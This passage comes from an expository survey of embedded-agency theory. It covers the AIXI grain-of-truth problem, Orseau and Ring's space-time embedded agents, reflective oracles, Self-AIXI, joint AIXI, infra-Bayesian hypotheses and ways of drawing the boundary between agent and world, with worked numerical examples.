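Suppose two AIXI agents play the heads-or-tails game, in which only one of them wants the choices to match. Each agent is part of the other's environment. But AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. So neither agent has its true environment among its hypotheses, and realizability fails.

A more powerful AIXI would have the same problem. Computer scientists study machines with an oracle, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to a book of answers that ordinary programs can't work out. Such a machine can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about machines with the same oracle. An AIXI with an oracle could perhaps model the original AIXI, but not another AIXI with the same oracle.

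Making both agents computable doesn't solve the problem either. If each predicts the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

Game theorists call the missing condition a "grain of truth". Each player's prior must give some probability to what the others actually do, even though all of them are choosing best responses to one another. Small examples have been easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every available strategy cooperates until some fixed date or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's date, one of these strategies is a best response. But this example covers only one known game, and its strategies all follow the same simple pattern.

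### Letting the environment compute the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the boundary between agent and environment. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its hardware or memory.

They do this in two stages. First they move the agent's program and memory into the environment, while a separate, unlimited computer still runs the agent. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. In the second stage the environment also runs the agent, so the agent gets only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides. Miles's model, by comparison, lets the environment replace an agent's brain but still treats brains and sensors as separate units.

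Actions and observations then disappear from the mathematics. Let π₁, π₂, … be the successive contents of the part of the world that holds the agent. The value of a sequence so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every possible πₜ. The environment ρ gives the probability of each, u scores the sequence, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest value. This length limit applies only to π₁, since the environment determines what happens to the agent afterwards.

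Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores 1 at every step while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. If gliders destroy it with probability 0.1 per step for one starting square and 0.01 for another, the hearts last 10 and 100 steps on average, so the second square is the better agent. A good enough square might learn to detect gliders and avoid them.

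They also show that no reinforcement learner can do well in every environment when the environment contains its program. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge a large gap in the framework: "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) objects that the framework gives no way to calculate these probabilities, and therefore no way to find the best agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that someone outside the world still has to choose the starting program. With l = 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of the maximum length, and comparing them to choose one means predicting what the whole environment would do with each.

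The equation therefore defines the best agent without explaining how it would think. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage, because the best agent will reason about itself as much as its environment rewards. But an agent can go wrong if it plans by treating its future versions as ordinary parts of the world. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a logical agent of this kind, which can put off an important task forever. Roughly, it doesn't act today because it expects a later version of itself to act, and every later version reasons the same way.

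### Reflective oracles

An accurate model of a world can be impossible if the model is part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant show why with the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so any definite map will be false, however much the mapmaker knows about the builders.

A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano invented in 2015, avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A machine can query it about whether the probability that a machine T outputs a certain symbol is above p. T may also query the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability and "no" otherwise.

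*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a machine designed to refute the oracle. The machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will output A with probability above one half. It outputs B if the answer is "yes" and A if the answer is "no".

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Resulting chance of A | Answer the rules require |
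|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always "no" |
| 70% | 30% | Always "no" |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 0% | 100% | Always "yes" |

Only the third row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip. The machine still does the opposite of each answer, but the answers are about the probability that it outputs A, which is one half. A mapmaker with such an oracle couldn't draw the road's actual route, but could give the correct probability of each possible route.

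The oracle also handles programs that never finish. If a program outputs A with probability 0.3, outputs B with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns A a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and assigns the rest to B. A machine can find the probability assigned to A by asking whether it is above one half, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of about 0.001.

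AIXI's hypotheses can now include all machines that use the oracle. The best response to such an environment needs only the same oracle, so the environments AIXI considers can contain agents as powerful as itself. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). According to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper did not fully solve the original problem, because it relied on agents that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their beliefs, and act as if it were true.

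Wyeth and colleagues complete the solution. They construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, together with the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. Players who know the game and play it repeatedly learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players don't know the game, the proof again needs agents that choose hypotheses at random.

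A computer can approximate a suitable reflective oracle with answers that eventually converge to the correct ones, though the user never knows how close they are. Nobody has proved that AIXI itself can be approximated in this way, so the version that is part of its environment may be easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underappreciated.

But the agents still have unlimited time to compute, and they must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself, since it already works out every consequence of its beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore let an agent model its equals, but they do not solve the problem of an agent being smaller than its world.

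### Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour

AIXI is uncertain about the environment but certain that it will always choose the best action. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is also uncertain about its own policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as predicting its own future behaviour instead of searching through all future sequences of actions. It estimates the return from taking each available action and then following its predicted behaviour, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

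This saves planning, but the agent has to predict its own actions correctly. Suppose it can stay at home for a return of 5 or go to a workshop, where it will earn 10 if it works and nothing if it idles. AIXI goes because it plans to work once there. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30% chance of working, it values the workshop at 3 and stays at home. It would choose to work if it went, because working earns more than idling, but it never goes and so never learns this.

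*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run success used unjustified assumptions. Its remedy is to have the agent pick an action at random with probability τ and otherwise pick the one it rates highest. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the agent in the example would go to the workshop 5% of the time and, once there, work 95% of the time. Its estimate for the workshop would eventually approach 9.5, well above 5. The paper proves that a Self-AIXI that explores in this way comes close to the best possible performance in the long run.

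Self-AIXI also needs its own policy to be among the policies it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to guarantee this. However, Self-AIXI still separates the agent from the world, because it starts with independent beliefs about itself and its environment. It therefore learns nothing about the world from its own actions except through the observations that follow.

### Joint AIXI and the environment that copies

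Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct change, which researchers had usually assumed would fail. Their "joint AIXI" treats the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as the output of a single unknown program, so the program must account for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts.

Actions therefore become evidence about which program is correct. Suppose two programs are equally likely, and the first gives pressing a button a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates pressing the button, it treats the first program as nine times as likely as the second. AIXI would still treat them as equally likely, because its programs take actions as inputs and don't predict them.

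Wyeth and Hutter tested this agent in a very simple environment, where it chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI learns this pattern whatever actions it takes. But for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will equal the action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. For example, if it gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 predictions, those probabilities would multiply to about 0.00003.

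The failure comes from programs that stop producing output. They take up some of the probability, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next symbol add up to less than 1. Suppose the agent has just chosen 1, and it gives probability 0.50 to a reward of 1, 0.01 to a reward of 0, and 0.49 to the sequence ending. The agent is almost certain that the reward will be 1 if the sequence continues, but it still gives that reward a probability of only 0.50.

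Dividing by the total, a step called normalization, raises the prediction to 0.50/0.51 = 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, joint AIXI's predictions approach certainty in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open question whether the result extends to environments with randomness, and they think it unlikely.

The harmful action sequences must be uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never choose one, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would behave badly. Joint AIXI is more powerful than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary for this reason. The assumption is unnecessary for an AIXI with a reflective oracle.

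### Agents that belong to a universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with joint prediction. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings, including how the agent learns. The prior favours simple universes. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its percepts and actions converge to the true probabilities.

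In these theories, the agent's beliefs about itself and about others are linked, which can change what it does. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects to do better by defecting. Now suppose the agent instead expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability s. Its expected score is 3s if it cooperates and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s if it defects, so it cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

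Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity leads to such beliefs. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes 2,000 bits, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. A universe with two similar agents is therefore simpler than one with two unrelated agents, so it starts with a higher probability. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

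They also prove that groups of these agents approach a new type of equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. This does not guarantee good results, because those beliefs can be wrong about choices that no agent makes.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. Evidential decision theory says it should, and its defenders point out that two cooperating copies earn 3 each instead of 1. Critics reply that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting gains at least 1 whatever the other does. The example of the agent that avoids the better path because only a cosmic ray would send it there also supports the critics. A complete theory would have to explain why an agent should consider the link between the two copies but not the link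 to the cosmic ray.

The agents still need unlimited computation to satisfy the grain of truth condition and still have separate lists of possible actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see them as a model for current AI agents based on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and percepts together.

### A small model of the agent and world together

Predicting an agent and its environment together can be much easier than predicting the environment alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin flip, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

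Suppose the readings are right 80% of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent holds the bit and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 0.94, and a third reading of 1 raises it to 0.985. An agent that might hold the bit any number of times needs infinitely many beliefs, so a full model of this environment has infinitely many states.

Now suppose a simple controller always resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and then resets it again, so long runs of holding never occur. Baltieri and colleagues show that a model of the controller and the environment together needs only five states.

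The small model can't predict what would happen if the controller held the bit ten times. If someone converts it into a model of the environment, every action the controller never takes leads to a sixth state that only marks a missing prediction. This is the same problem as conditioning on an action with probability zero. A program that learns only from its own behaviour may therefore learn a compact model that predicts well but can't compare its usual actions with alternatives.

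### Hypotheses that leave things unsaid

The theories above try to put the true world among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a coauthor writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In the simplest form of the theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The hypothesis "every second symbol is 0", for example, includes every way of filling in the other symbols, so it can be true of a world too complicated for the agent to describe.

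The agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected value is highest. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a bridge is open nine days out of ten and that crossing it is worth 10, and that a tunnel is worth something between 2 and 20, with unknown odds. The bridge is worth 9 on average and the tunnel may be worth only 2, so the agent takes the bridge. A Bayesian who considered all values from 2 to 20 equally likely would expect 11 from the tunnel and choose that.

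This weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, because the true world must still belong to one of the sets. The approach can also make the agent too cautious. A hypothesis that rules out very little has a very bad worst case, so a guarantee based on it may be almost useless.

Work on such agents has recently become more practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) finds that these agents handle worst cases better than classical reinforcement learning agents do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and must discover which credal set is correct. Kosoy has also proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which applies to agents inside the physical world and departs much further from AIXI.

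### Who draws the line between agent and world

All these theories except Orseau and Ring's assume a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes such a boundary with four maps, whose names come from a military model of decision-making. The soda-can robot can serve as an example.

| Map | What it does | In the soda-can robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns the environment's state into an observation | The gauge gives a reading of the battery |
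| Orient | Turns the observation into an internal state | The program updates its estimate of the charge |
| Decide | Turns the internal state into an action | The program chooses to search, wait or recharge |
| Execute | Turns the action into a change in the environment | The motors move the robot and drain the battery |

The agent observes the full state if the first map gives every state a different observation. The agent can improve any of the four maps, for instance by cleaning its camera, adding memory, searching further ahead or building another arm. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) uses a similar set of maps and limits the agent's capacity to sense, compute and act, though the agent may be able to change these limits.

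*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* acknowledges that the boundary between agent and environment is a choice of description rather than a fact about the world. A note that a robot leaves for itself could count as part of its internal state or as part of its environment. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them can matter to an agent whose goal refers to one side of the boundary. For example, an agent that wants a certain internal state might come to regard the whole universe as internal, which would extend its goal to everything.

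Another approach is to start with a physical system and ask whether it can count as an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with inputs, internal states and an output that depends only on its current internal state. An interpretation of the machine consists of a POMDP and a rule that assigns a belief to each internal state. It must meet two conditions:

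- whenever an input changes the internal state, the assigned belief changes as Bayes' rule requires;
- the machine's output is always the best action for the assigned belief.

The five-value counter for the tiger problem fits this definition. Its values from −2 to 2 correspond to beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Each new reading moves the counter to the value that matches the correct updated belief, and an agent using the counter opens a door exactly when the best policy does.

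The agent that remembers only its last two readings doesn't meet the definition, because the same internal state would have to represent two different beliefs. Its memory can be "right, right" after only those two readings, when the tiger is on the right with probability 0.97, or after "left, right, right", when that probability is 0.85. The definition therefore excludes machines that update their beliefs only approximately, as most real machines probably do.

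The interpretation depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. If someone connected the counter to a source of random noise, with no doors and no tiger, the interpretation would still be consistent, but the beliefs it assigns to the machine would be false. The interpretation is also not unique. The machine never receives the rewards, so a POMDP with all the rewards doubled fits it equally well.

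Biehl and Virgo also assume that someone has already separated the machine from the rest of the world, and they cite attempts to identify such individuals in simulated worlds. The Game of Life shows why identifying them is difficult. An observer can call a square of cells the agent, as Orseau and Ring do at the first step, but the pattern in those cells may later move out of them or merge with another pattern.
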